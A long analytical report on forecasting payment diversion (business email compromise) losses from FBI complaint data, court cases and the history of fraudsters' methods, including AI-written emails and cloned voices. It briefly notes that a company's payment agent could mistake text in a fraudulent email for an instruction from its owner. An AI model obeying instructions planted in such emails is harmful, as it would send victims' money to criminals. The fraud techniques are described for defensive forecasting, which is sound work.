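# Forecasting payment fraud with AI agents and cloned voices from the record of business email compromise

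## What payment diversion fraud is and what has to be forecast

In payment diversion fraud, a criminal poses as somebody the victim trusts and gets the victim to send money to the wrong bank account. Often the victim owes the money, to a supplier or a solicitor, and the criminal changes only the destination. American police call the crime business email compromise, or BEC, because the criminal usually writes from a hijacked mailbox or an address that closely resembles a familiar one. The FBI collects victims' complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and has BEC figures going back to October 2013.

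The name "business email compromise" has become a little too narrow. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines it to also cover criminals who compromise "phone numbers and virtual meeting applications". A fake voice on a video call that leads to a wire transfer therefore belongs in the same category as a fake invoice, which makes it easier to use the old record to think about new methods.

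### One invoice in five stages

FDIC OIG's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* describes an ordinary case from October 2020. The notice comes from the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits.

**Gathering information.** Accomplices of a man named Abdulafeez Adebiyi got access to emails between two companies, from which he learned that one had just invoiced the other for more than a million dollars for completed work. Fraudsters can also get such information without breaking into email. The construction magazine ENR reported on a ring that opened an account with a seller of construction project data, bought details of dozens of projects and then posed as the contractors. Prosecutors said that scheme netted $14 million.

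**Making the request.** Adebiyi registered a domain name one letter different from the supplier's and wrote to the customer as the supplier's president. He said the supplier had changed banks and gave the new account details. The debt was real, so only the sender and the account in the message were false.

**Passing the payer's checks.** Somebody at the paying company has to accept the change. Adebiyi's victim did, and so did Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator that received emails in 2018 announcing a new bank account for its longtime steel supplier. The emails had poor grammar and inconsistent phone numbers, according to *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's commentary on the resulting lawsuit. Nobody at Studco phoned the supplier, so the company skipped callback verification,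 in which the payer confirms a request by phoning a number it already had and ignores any number that came with the request.

**The transfer.** The payer's bank then sends the money as its customer instructed. In 2025, 86% of the payments that BEC victims described to the FBI went by wire or through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that American banks use for routine transfers. Studco made four ACH payments, over $550,000 in all, that carried the supplier's name but someone else's account number. The receiving credit union's software flagged such mismatches hundreds or thousands of times a day, but no employee read the flags. Virginia's commercial code permits this, because a bank that does not know of a mismatch may rely on the account number alone. Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), arguing for the credit union in *Brief in Opposition*, say that almost no institution checks the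 name because manually reviewing every mismatch would bring payments to a halt.

**Taking the money out.** The money goes into a receiving account, also called a mule account, often in another person's name. Adebiyi's group emptied theirs through cryptocurrency purchases, cashier's checks and further wires. In the Studco case, the account holder was a longtime credit union customer who thought the deposits were related to real estate. Larger rings divide the labour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* describes a scheme that stole more than $38 million. One man, who received 17 years in prison, coordinated with partners overseas and directed the opening of accounts in several states, while others set up shell companies or dealt with banks under invented identities. This stage needs people, documents and accounts that banks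 have not yet closed, so sending ten times as many emails does not automatically give a ring ten times as many accounts.

### Who loses, and why a transfer is hard to undo

The company that paid usually bears the loss. Studco sued the credit union and won at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2025. Hardy and colleagues explain the court's reasoning that a receiving bank is liable only if an individual employee actually knew that the name and account number did not match, and that otherwise the loss falls on whoever dealt with the scammer.

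Sometimes the supplier is at risk as well. The lawyer Brandon Abshier describes an Ohio case in which a customer wired about $44,000 for railway materials to a fraudster. The trial court held that the supplier must bear the loss because the fake emails appeared to come from the supplier's email account. An appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2026, noting that the supplier was in Maryland and the new bank account was in New Mexico, under the name of a person the customer had never dealt with in nearly two decades. It said the customer should "at a minimum" have telephoned. The judges did not decide whether Ohio should place such losses on the party best able to prevent them, because neither side had challenged that rule.

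Home buyers are exposed in much the same way and have less practice at making large payments. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice lists buyers, sellers, attorneys, title companies and agents as targets, and describes criminals who watch a purchase from inside one participant's mailbox before asking for the payment to go to a different account. In August 2025 a group of buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. Their own bank and their attorneys tried and failed to recover the money, but the whole sum was still at the receiving bank when the FBI asked it for a freeze. If the thieves had moved the money sooner, the buyers would have had little recourse.

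In stolen-card fraud, by contrast, the cardholder never agreed to the payment. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* explains that in Britain the bank must refund such a payment quickly unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest. Card payments also settle with a delay and may be reversed through a chargeback. A transfer between accounts is typically final, and Albu notes in the payments publication The Paypers that criminals can spread the money across several accounts within minutes.

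The law adds to the difficulty because the victim authorised the payment. Britain's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a bank must generally carry out its customer's instruction, and *APP fraud*, a guide by the law firm Payne Hicks Beach, concludes that a victim who authorised the payment will rarely succeed against the paying bank. (APP stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a transfer that a fraudster tricks the customer into making.) Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to reimburse certain customers, but another law firm's guide, CMS's *APP fraud*, gives the limit as £85,000. An invoice like the one Adebiyi diverted is worth many times that.

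### Where AI enters

AI can enter this sequence in three places, and they call for separate estimates.

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. Criminals' use of agents would mostly affect the first two stages of the fraud, where an agent could read a long mailbox, find the invoice about to fall due, and write to the customer in the supplier's usual style. The FBI already notes that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails in the name of a chief executive. Clumsy messages like those sent to Studco should become rarer, so staff who have learned to look for bad grammar would lose that clue.

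Synthetic voice, computer-generated speech that imitates a particular person, belongs to the third stage. A payer who hesitates may then receive a call in the voice of the supplier's finance director. This is inbound confirmation, in which the requester starts the call, voice message or meeting and the payer accepts it as proof. Cloned speech exploits that trust, but it is much less effective against a callback, because the payer dials a number it already had and reaches the real supplier, unless the criminal has also taken over that phone line.

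Payer agents are AI agents that the victim organisation uses to process invoices or make payments. A criminal who encounters one no longer has to persuade a person, but it is unclear whether that helps the criminal. The agent could compare every new account with years of payment history and stop a payment to a New Mexico bank that no employee had noticed. It could also mistake a sentence in a fraudulent email for an instruction from its owner.

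We cannot yet separate these effects using the complaint data. Of the 24,768 BEC complaints that the FBI received for 2025, 135 mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of all BEC losses. These figures include only victims who noticed or suspected AI and said so. A bookkeeper who pays a well-written false invoice cannot tell whether AI wrote it, so the 1% is a poor measure of AI's contribution.

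### The loss formula

Since AI's contribution does not show up directly, it has to be estimated through the quantities that make up a loss. There are four:

loss = attempts × success rate × amount × (1 − recovery rate)

Attempts are fraudulent requests for payment. The success rate is the share of those requests that victims pay, the amount is the average sum per paid request, and the recovery rate is the share of the paid money that banks or police freeze or return. The numbers below are invented.

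| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Paid requests | Amount | Recovery rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $50,000 | 20% | $8 million |
| Twice the attempts, half the success rate | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | $50,000 | 20% | $8 million |
| Twice the attempts, same success rate | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | $50,000 | 20% | $16 million |
| Starting point with better recovery | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $50,000 | 60% | $4 million |

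In the second row, twice as many requests are each half as likely to work, so victims lose the same amount as before. A security company's announcement that fraudulent emails have doubled therefore doesn't show that losses have risen. This combination is plausible because criminals presumably go after the best targets first, and if extra messages cost almost nothing, they will send them to people less and less likely to pay. AI could also increase both the number of messages and how convincing each one is, and losses would then rise faster than either factor alone.

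The success rate must be measured over the same attempts that the forecaster counts. A forecaster who counts every email sent, including those that a spam filter stops, must use the success rate per email sent, which is lower than the rate per email delivered. The recovery rate is the share of stolen money that is returned, not the share of victims who get their money back. If one victim gets back all of $10,000 and another gets back none of $190,000, half the victims have recovered their money but the recovery rate is only 5%.

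Real cases seldom reveal all four numbers. In one prosecution, the U.S. Department of Justice said that a ring had tried to take at least $10.4 million and that its victims lost at least $2,389,130, or 23% of the attempted amount. That percentage combines the success rate with the recovery rate, because thieves can fail to get the money either when the victim refuses to send it or when a bank freezes it afterwards. It probably also overstates the criminals' success, because investigators are more likely to find the requests that worked than the ones somebody deleted.

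### Two quantities and a starting point

The formula serves two forecasts. The first is of the yearly BEC loss reported to the FBI, which was $3.05 billion for 2025. The FBI compiles reported loss from victims' complaints. Its much larger figure for exposed loss also includes attempted transfers and draws on bank and police reports as well; the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) put exposed loss at $55 billion for the decade to the end of 2023. Reported loss is the better target because the FBI publishes it every year under the same heading, so a forecast can be checked against it. It does not match the formula perfectly, because some victims never complain and it is unclear from the FBI's notes on its data to what extent analysts subtract money that a bank later freezes.

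The other quantity is a single organisation's expected yearly loss, which is the average over all possible outcomes for the year, weighted by their probability. Take an invented firm that receives 40 fraudulent requests a year and pays one in a thousand of them. If each payment is $250,000 and 20% of it is recovered, the firm's expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × $250,000 × 0.8, or $8,000 a year. In about 24 years out of 25 it loses nothing, and in the remaining one it loses about $200,000. The average is the right figure for deciding whether a control is worth its price, but a firm that a $200,000 loss would bankrupt also has to consider the roughly 4% chance of that loss each year.

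The national figure can rise because more victims file complaints, even if the firm's risk is unchanged. The firm can also greatly reduce its own risk by changing how it approves new bank details, without noticeably affecting the national figure.

Both forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 in 100 similar firms paid a false invoice last year, the first estimate for any one of them is 3%, before accounting for its particular habits. For the national total, the base rate is past growth. Reported BEC losses rose about 3% overall between 2023 and 2025, when the FBI was already warning about criminals' use of generative AI.

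Forecasting starts from the base rate because the cases people remember are a skewed sample. Prosecutors and newspapers describe frauds that worked, mostly large ones, and not the payments a clerk stopped with a phone call, so a forecaster can't tell from those cases how many attempts failed. Anyone who starts from the base rate and still expects losses to triple has to explain which of the four factors will cause the increase, and why it hasn't done so already.

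A forecaster has to judge which past fraud to use for comparison. Over the same two years, reported losses to investment fraud rose by 89%, so a forecaster who treated all online fraud as one class would expect far faster growth than one who looked at BEC alone. BEC is the closer match for payments that companies make to suppliers, so forecasts for those payments should rely mostly on BEC's own history. Payer agents have hardly any history, so estimates for them have to rely on similar cases and need a wider range of error.

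## Assembling the loss record and correcting for its gaps

The national forecast starts from past growth in reported loss, so this section sets out the yearly figures in full. Each FBI annual report gives figures for three years. The FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report* and *2023 Internet Crime Report* together cover 2018 to 2023, and the 2025 report adds 2024 and 2025.

The earlier rows are calculated from a published total and growth rate. Britton (2025), in *2024 FBI IC3 Report*, a post for the email security company Abnormal, reports that BEC losses totaled $17.1 billion over the decade to 2024 and that annual losses rose 1,025% from 2015. Together with the later rows, these figures imply losses of about $246 million in 2015 and roughly $1.1 billion in 2016 and 2017 combined.

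| Year | Complaints | Reported loss | Change in loss | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | about $246 million | – | – |
| 2016 and 2017 together | – | about $1.1 billion | – | – |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.298 billion | – | $63,700 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.777 billion | +37% | $74,700 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.867 billion | +5% | $96,400 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.396 billion | +28% | $120,100 |
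| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.742 billion | +14% | $125,600 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | +7% | $137,100 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | −6% | $129,200 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | +10% | $123,000 |

Reported loss grew about sevenfold between 2015 and 2019, or 64% a year, and then by about 16% a year until 2022. After that it rose, fell and rose again, and in 2025 it was only 11% above its 2022 level. US consumer prices rose by roughly 10% over those three years, so inflation accounts for nearly all of that increase.

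Between 2019 and 2022, losses grew because the mean loss per complaint rose by 68%, while the number of complaints fell by 8%. Since 2023, complaints have risen by 15% and the mean loss has fallen by 10%. Criminals using automation to reach smaller companies would produce this pattern, but so would victims of small frauds becoming more willing to report them.

A forecaster can expect the published loss for a given year to stay the same in later reports, which makes the series a convenient forecasting target. The FBI warns that its statistics describe a point in time and may change, but the 2023 loss is identical to the dollar in the 2023 report, the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and the 2025 report.

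### How much of the early growth was reporting

IC3 was receiving more complaints of every kind while BEC grew. The FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* gives 288,012 complaints for 2015 and 467,361 for 2019, a rise of 62%. If the whole rise came from victims becoming more willing to complain, and BEC victims changed as much as everyone else, BEC losses would still have grown about 4.4-fold after correcting for it.

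Correcting by dollar losses reduces BEC's growth more. Losses from all other crimes roughly doubled over those four years, from about $0.85 billion to $1.7 billion. Dividing BEC's growth by the growth in those losses leaves about a 3.6-fold increase. This probably overcorrects, since some of the doubling must have been additional crime.

Both corrections assume that BEC victims' reporting habits changed no more than other victims' did, and there is reason to doubt this. In June 2016 the FBI added a section for transaction details to its complaint form. In February 2018 it set up a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. A company that had just wired money to a thief now had a practical reason to file quickly.

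Even if none of the increase in BEC complaints reflected additional crime, losses would still have more than doubled between 2015 and 2019, because the mean loss rose so much. The FBI counted 164,982 BEC victims in complaints from October 2013 to the end of 2023. Subtracting the yearly counts from 2018 onward leaves about 38,000 for the first four and a quarter years, or about 9,000 a year, compared with 23,775 in 2019.

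Actual losses therefore probably grew 25% to 45% a year in the early phase, well below 64% but still far faster than at any time since 2022. Anyone who argues that AI will bring back the early growth rate should use the corrected range.

Total complaints are a worse yardstick for the later years, because the way complaints reach the FBI probably changed. IC3 complaints from the United Kingdom fell from 288,355 in 2023 to 102,692 in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. The FBI does not explain the drop, but a change in intake is much more likely than such a large fall in the number of British victims. IC3's total rose by 15% between 2023 and 2025, or by 70% if British complaints are left out. Since people outside Britain were complaining more, a general fall in reporting can't explain why BEC losses stayed nearly flat.

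### Losses that never reach the FBI

Many victims never file a complaint. When the FBI infiltrated Hive, a group that locked companies' files and demanded payment, it found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had told law enforcement. The reporting rate for BEC is probably higher, because a fast complaint may get the victim's money back, while a company that pays a ransom may prefer silence.

The FBI's exposed-loss figures give an upper limit on the share of incidents reported as complaints. From October 2013 to December 2023, the FBI counted 305,033 BEC incidents from complaints, the police and bank filings. Complaints account for at most 54% of them, assuming one incident per victim. Some incidents reach none of these channels, so the true reporting share should be lower. If between 20% and 54% of incidents led to complaints in 2025, that year's 24,768 complaints imply 46,000 to 124,000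 incidents, including some in which no money was sent.

The missing incidents also seem to be larger. Exposed loss averaged about $132,000 per victim in the complaints and about $241,000 per incident in the rest. Large companies may go straight to their bank or to a local FBI office. The FBI says its ransomware figures similarly leave out cases that organisations report directly to field offices.

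As a result, three very different totals for BEC circulate. *Key Takeaways from the 2023 FBI IC3 Report* (Britton, 2024) gives the smallest.

| Total to the end of 2023 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | Yearly reported losses, added together |
| $21.7 billion | Exposed loss in victims' complaints since October 2013 |
| $55.5 billion | Exposed loss since October 2013 from complaints, police and bank filings |

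The largest total is a poor base for a forecast because it includes attempted transfers, but it is still useful for checking the trend. The FBI reported that this running total rose by 9% during 2023, which means it grew by about $4.6 billion, compared with an average of $5.5 billion a year over the preceding nine years. By this wider measure, too, BEC was not accelerating as generative AI spread.

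Under-reporting makes any forecast in dollars too low, but it doesn't affect the growth rate if the same share of victims complains each year. If 40% complain in one year and 50% two years later, reported loss rises by 25% without any more crime. Publicity about cloned voices could easily cause such an increase in complaints, so a forecaster should expect some of any future rise in reported loss to come from awareness.

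Surveys don't depend on victims filing complaints, but they can count failed attempts as well as losses. *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (Nacha, 2025) reports that 63% of organisations experienced BEC in 2024, according to the Association for Financial Professionals, whose members manage companies' cash and payments. The United States has around six million firms with employees, and the FBI received 21,442 BEC complaints that year. Even allowing for heavy under-reporting, 63% cannot be the share of ordinary firms that lost money. Most of the organisations must have received attempts that failed, and firms with treasury staff are larger than average and attract more attempts. The survey is therefore evidence that organisations of this kind are normally targeted, not that they normally lose money.

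Cyber insurers' claim totals leave out uninsured firms and losses below the deductible. The totals also rise when an insurer sells more policies, so claims per policy and the mean claim are more useful.

Britain's banks compile their own figures on invoice scams from customers' cases, so the British series depends less on victims reporting to the police. It covers only transfers that customers authorised. Australian authorities, who call the crime payment redirection, combine reports from several bodies. Adding these national totals to the FBI's could count some cases twice, because about 4% of the BEC victims who complained to the FBI by the end of 2023 were outside the United States.

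### What the FBI counts as BEC, and as a loss

The FBI has widened its definition of BEC. In 2020 it described BEC as a scam against "businesses (not individuals) working with foreign suppliers", and counted it in the same row of its statistics as email account compromise, the same fraud against individuals. By 2023 the definition also covered individuals, domestic suppliers, and fraud through phone numbers and virtual meetings. Each addition could bring in cases that analysts would once have filed elsewhere, so the series somewhat overstates growth in the original crime.

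The BEC total may be too high or too low because each complaint receives only one crime type and neighbouring categories overlap. A fake email that redirects a house deposit could count as BEC, real estate fraud or spoofing (the use of a falsified sender or caller identity). Spoofing had its own row in 2019, with losses of $300 million, or 17% of BEC losses that year. In 2023 losses from real estate fraud fell by $252 million while BEC losses rose by $204 million. The FBI does not say that it moved cases between the two categories, and the changes may be unrelated. But a modest change in how analysts sort complaints about home purchases could account for that year's entire 7% rise in BEC losses.

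Trends in losses by age group are even less reliable. BEC losses among complainants aged 30 to 59 rose by 84% between 2024 and 2025, from $871 million to $1.6 billion, while total BEC losses rose by 10%. The number of BEC complainants under 60 who gave an age rose by two thirds over the same period, so most of the apparent surge is probably due to more people reporting their age.

It is harder to tell what the FBI counts as a loss. The FBI calls its figures adjusted losses. According to its 2023 notes on the data, analysts "adjust the total loss", and according to its 2025 notes, they remove duplicate losses as far as possible. Neither set of notes mentions subtracting money that a bank has frozen or returned. In the introduction to its 2023 report, the FBI even describes the year's total for all crimes as "potential losses".

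A 2020 case also hints that returned money stays in the totals. A company wired $60 million to a fraudulent account in Hong Kong, and the FBI's St. Louis office and partners in Hong Kong recovered all of it. Missouri ranked 23rd among the states for victims that year but 7th for losses, with $115.9 million. Without $60 million of that, it would have ranked 19th for losses. The evidence is weak because the FBI does not identify the company's home state, and Missouri may have had other large cases.

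Comparing the two smaller totals in the table above helps show what the adjustment does remove. Victims' complaints contain $21.7 billion of exposed loss, and the yearly reported losses add up to $14.3 billion, a difference of $7.4 billion. The FBI's team froze $538 million in 2023, for all crimes. Even if it had frozen that much in each of its first six years, the sum would be $3.2 billion, less than half of the difference. Analysts must also be removing something else, most plausibly transfers that victims never completed.

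The best working assumption is that reported loss counts the money victims sent, before any of it is returned. The FBI's number then corresponds to attempts × success rate × amount in the loss formula, and faster freezing would help victims without lowering the published total. The possible error is limited because the FBI froze $679 million in 2025 across all crimes, equal to 22% of that year's BEC losses. BEC victims' final losses after freezes would therefore be between about $2.4 billion and $3.0 billion.

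### A few very large thefts

Some BEC losses are hundreds of times larger than the mean. In March 2023 a construction project in the New York area lost $50 million, of which banks froze nearly $46 million. That one complaint made up 1.7% of the year's reported BEC loss. Removing it lowers the 2023 mean from about $137,100 to $134,800 and shrinks the fall in the mean between 2023 and 2024 by almost 30%.

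The Hong Kong wire affects the trend more. Reported losses rose by only $90 million in 2020, so if the FBI left the $60 million in the total, one transfer that the victim recovered in full accounted for two thirds of that year's increase.

The effect is stronger in smaller groups. In 2025, 73 BEC complainants under 20 reported losing $15.1 million, about $207,000 each, while complainants in their twenties lost about $37,000 each. Four of the 73 were 17 or younger and lost $10,750 in total. A few large cases, perhaps filed by young employees for their companies, must account for the rest. The District of Columbia's losses from all internet crime rose from $46 million in 2023 to $292 million in 2024, then fell to $97 million in 2025, although it had between 3,100 and 3,900 complaints each year.

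Few victims also lose an amount close to the mean. If ten firms lose $20,000 each and an eleventh loses $1.2 million, the mean loss is about $127,000, but no firm lost close to that. The FBI publishes no median for BEC, but the typical loss is almost certainly well below $123,000. An organisation that uses the mean in its forecast will overstate its most likely loss.

A second distortion lowers the mean. The FBI calculates its average loss across all crimes by dividing by every complaint, including those with no loss, and in 2024 only 256,256 of 859,532 complaints reported an actual loss. BEC complaints presumably also include some failed attempts, which would pull the mean below the "amount" in the loss formula. If more companies now report attempts they stopped, the mean will keep falling even if successful thefts do not get smaller.

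These large cases make any single year a bad starting point for the national forecast. A year with a $50 million theft will make the next year look like an improvement. Averaging over several years reduces the problem. The forecast's upper range also has to leave room for a theft larger than any so far, because losses can't fall below zero but a single theft can exceed $60 million.

### Why investment fraud grew and BEC did not

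The gap between BEC and investment fraud is too wide for these flaws to explain. In 2019 BEC accounted for half of all losses reported to IC3. By 2025 its share had fallen to 15%, although BEC losses had grown by 71%. The table below splits the change since 2023 into the number of complaints and the mean loss.

| Crime, 2023 to 2025 | Complaints | Mean loss per complaint | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
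| BEC | +15% | −10% | +3% |
| Investment fraud | +84% | +3% | +89% |
| Tech support fraud | +27% | +81% | +131% |
| Government impersonation | +128% | −11% | +102% |

The mean loss hardly changed, so investment fraud must have grown because criminals found and persuaded more victims. One possible reason is that they had more workers to hold conversations. The FBI attributes much of the crime to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. AI may also help them reach more people. Complaints that mention it made up 7% of investment fraud losses in 2025, compared with 1% of BEC losses.

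The money also takes a different route. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion in investment losses for 2025. A victim who sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform can pay the criminal without a receiving bank that might freeze the account. BEC thieves still depend largely on bank transfers, so they need a supply of accounts to receive the money.

Whether the payer is a company or an individual may matter most. Tech support fraud and government impersonation also doubled or more, and like investment fraud they mostly target individuals, whose payments nobody else has to approve. A company's payment may pass through a clerk, a manager and a bank that knows its usual suppliers. The number of invoices worth stealing is also limited, whereas almost anyone with savings could be targeted by an investment scam. The contrast isn't perfect, because some BEC victims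 are private home buyers, and the FBI's totals don't separate the effects of controls, accounts and the supply of targets.

Changes in reporting explain only a little of the rise in yearly investment complaints since 2023. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. If all of them had then filed complaints, they would account for about a tenth of that rise.

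The comparison gives the forecast a measured example of how fast a fraud can grow when criminals reach more victims each year and the loss per victim holds steady. BEC would have to start growing this way for its losses to double in two years. BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025, the largest yearly increase since 2019, while complaints of all kinds from outside Britain rose by 33%.

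## How attackers changed their methods as defences spread

Reported BEC losses have barely grown since 2022, but criminals have changed their methods repeatedly since the FBI began recording them. The success rate in the loss formula depends on the criminals' methods as well as the victims' defences, so past changes in method help a forecaster judge how long a defence stays effective.

### Suppliers, executives and tax forms

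The FBI has given two accounts of how BEC began. In its 2019 annual report, the FBI wrote that the scams of 2013 routinely started with the hacked or imitated email account of a chief executive or finance chief. The FBI's *Internet Crime Complaint Center's (IC3) Scam Alerts* (2014), written closer to the events, puts supplier fraud at the start. For more than a year, businesses had complained of messages from a supplier's email account asking them to wire invoice payments to a new account. They discovered the fraud when the real supplier asked to be paid for goods it had delivered. The average loss was about $55,000.

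Criminals were impersonating executives and sending fake invoices by January 2015, when the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015) listed the two as separate versions of BEC and noted that requests could also come by telephone or fax. BEC therefore probably didn't begin with crude fake executives and progress to invoices. The FBI also advised companies to verify significant transactions outside email, for instance by phone. Seven months later it added that the payer should use a previously known number, and some banks told it they were holding international wires for longer to check them. Callback verification and payment holds are therefore both more than eleven years old.

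By that August update, which the data-breach blogger Dissent (2015) reposted in *FBI updates PSA on Business Email Scam*, criminals had also begun to pose as lawyers handling a confidential matter. They pressed the victim to act quickly or secretly, often at the end of the working day or week. An employee who believes a payment is secret is less likely to ask a colleague about it.

In early 2016 some criminals stopped asking for money and instead posed as executives to ask personnel departments for employees' W-2 forms, the yearly pay and tax statements issued by American employers. They used the forms to file false tax returns in the employees' names. According to the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, companies that had recognised and avoided the older scam fell for this one. Supplier fraud also came back that year, as complaints from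 businesses with regular foreign suppliers rose by 50%. In some cases the criminals redirected all of a supplier's incoming payments instead of one invoice.

### House purchases

In 2016, many criminals began targeting house purchases. Much of the information they need is public, because listing sites show which homes are under contract and who the agent is. The criminals often ask for a wire transfer instead of the planned cheque. The means below come from the FBI's yearly figures for BEC complaints connected to real estate.

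| Year | Victims | Loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 194 | $8.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2016 | 918 | $75.6 million | $82,400 |
| 2017 | 2,033 | $219.1 million | $107,800 |
| 2018 | 2,593 | $242.9 million | $93,700 |
| 2019 | 2,243 | $241.5 million | $107,700 |
| 2020 | 1,796 | $258.4 million | $143,900 |
| 2021 | 2,149 | $430.5 million | $200,300 |
| 2022 | 2,284 | $446.1 million | $195,300 |

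By mid-2018 title companies were telling the FBI that they now verified every change of payment details before releasing money. Over the next two years the number of real-estate victims fell by 31%, while all BEC complaints fell by only 5%, as one would expect if the checks worked. Losses did not fall, however, and by 2022 the mean loss was twice its 2018 level. The FBI attributes some of the increase to rising property prices, but American house prices rose by only about 50% over those years, so criminals may also have become better at choosing expensive purchases.

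FNF's *IC3 Warns of Business Email Compromise Scams* gives a rare figure for attempted fraud near the peak. The title insurer knew of attempts to divert $22.3 million in one June, apparently in 2018. Criminals got $3.9 million, or 17%, and FNF reported recovering $1.4 million of that. The true success rate by value was probably lower, because fraudulent requests that recipients simply deleted were not counted.

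### Gift cards and wages

Two variants that spread in 2018 targeted staff who don't approve wires. In one, someone posing as a manager asks an employee to buy several gift cards for a work event or as a present. The FBI received 1,164 complaints about this scam between January 2017 and August 2018, more than 90% in the last six months. Losses totaled $1.02 million, an average of under $900 per complaint.

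In payroll diversion, a criminal posing as an employee asks the personnel or payroll department to send that employee's wages to a new account, usually one attached to a prepaid card. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* reports 1,053 complaints and $8.3 million in losses from January 2018 to June 2019, about $7,900 per complaint. Thieves had already been stealing wages for several years by breaking into employees' payroll accounts when BEC criminals began doing it by simply emailing the payroll office.

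Criminals stole about $9 million through these variants, out of roughly $2 billion lost to BEC over the same period. The variants show that criminals look for requests that ordinary staff can fulfil without approval.

### Where the money went

Criminals also changed how they took the money out. The FBI first identified cryptocurrency in BEC cases in 2018, and by 2021 the exposed loss in such cases was just over $40 million. The victim's payment may go straight to a cryptocurrency exchange, or pass first through an account opened with the identity documents of a victim of another scam, such as a romance scam.

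Complaints to the FBI probably understate how much BEC money is converted to cryptocurrency, because the payer usually doesn't know it will be converted. A company that wires money to a custodial account, which a bank holds on behalf of an exchange's customers, sees an ordinary bank transfer and will probably report one. In 2025, the FBI recorded cryptocurrency in 1,526 BEC complaints with losses of $83.8 million, or 2.7% of the total.

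The change is easier to see in where the receiving accounts were. The FBI publishes running totals of the exposed loss victims reported, separately for receiving accounts inside and outside the United States. Subtracting each total from the next gives the exposed loss for the period between them.

| Period | Sent to US accounts | Sent abroad | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 to July 2019 | $3.5 billion | $4.8 billion | 42% |
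| August 2019 to December 2021 | $5.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 65% |
| 2022 | $3.9 billion | $0.6 billion | 87% |
| 2023 | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 90% |

These amounts include attempted transfers, and a few very large wires could distort the early period, but the shift is too big to be an accident of the data. Criminals are likely using exchanges and payment processors with accounts at American banks, which let them receive the money domestically and move it abroad themselves within minutes. The FBI said growth in payments to such accounts contributed directly to the rise in exposed loss during 2023.

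### Online meetings with a frozen picture

The online-meeting fraud that the FBI described from 2019 to 2021 is the closest precedent for the synthetic-video fraud that people worry about today. The criminal took over the mailbox of a chief executive or finance chief and invited employees to a meeting, where they saw a still picture of the executive with no sound or faked audio. The criminal claimed that the video or sound wasn't working properly and gave the payment instructions in the meeting's chat or in a follow-up email.

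The FBI also described two simpler versions that didn't require imitating a face or voice. Some criminals used an employee's hijacked mailbox to join meetings and learn about the company's daily business. Others emailed an employee from the boss's account, saying the boss was stuck in an online meeting and needed the employee to make a transfer.

The FBI attributed the increase to the pandemic, which had moved routine business online. It published no count or total loss, so forecasters can conclude that the method existed but not how common or costly it was. The episode does show that a poor imitation could be enough. The meeting made the request seem familiar, and the technical excuse covered what the criminal couldn't fake. Better synthetic video removes the need for the excuse, so it should help criminals most with employees whom a frozen picture would have made suspicious.

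### Phone numbers that seemed to confirm the change

The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise The 12 Billion Dollar Scam*, published in July 2018, shows that payers had already begun to check changes to bank details. Banks reported calls acknowledging a change of payment details, and some victims couldn't tell the false conversations from real ones. Criminals gain from making such calls only if payers check. The FBI suggested that the two parties agree on a code phrase in advance.

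Four years later the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report* described an "increasingly prevalent tactic" of imitating real businesses' phone numbers to confirm false bank details, but again gave no count. This is simple if the criminal makes the call, because software lets callers choose the number the recipient sees. The payer sees the title company's number and accepts the call as confirmation. Calling that number back would defeat the fraud, since a false caller display does not redirect outgoing calls.

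In a more worrying example from the FBI, victims said they had called a title company or estate agent on a known number and later found out that the number had been "spoofed". Faking caller ID can't redirect a call that the victim makes, so either the criminal had diverted the phone line or the number the victim had was false, perhaps because it came from the signature of an earlier fraudulent email.

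The FBI does not say whether the criminals had taken over a real phone line or the payer had a false number on record. Criminals can take over a mobile number through a SIM swap, in which they persuade a phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The FBI received only 1,075 complaints about SIM swaps in 2023 and 971 in 2025, across all types of crime. Those figures would not include diverted office lines, but a false number in the payer's records seems more likely. If so, callbacks remain reliable as long as the payer takes the number from a source the criminal could not have altered, such as the original signed contract.

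### How long each change took

The table below sets each change against the stage of the fraud that it altered and the control or opening that came before it.

| Change | When it appeared | Stage altered | What came before | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices and faked executives | By 2013 | Making the request | Opening: companies arranging payments by email | Unknown |
| Fake lawyers demanding secrecy | By August 2015 | Passing the payer's checks | Control: advice to verify outside email, January 2015 | Up to 7 months |
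| Requests for W-2 forms | Early 2016 | Making the request | Control: warnings about false wires, 2014–2015 | 1 to 2 years |
| House purchases | 2016–2018 | Gathering information; making the request | Opening: public listings and inexperienced payers | Unclear |
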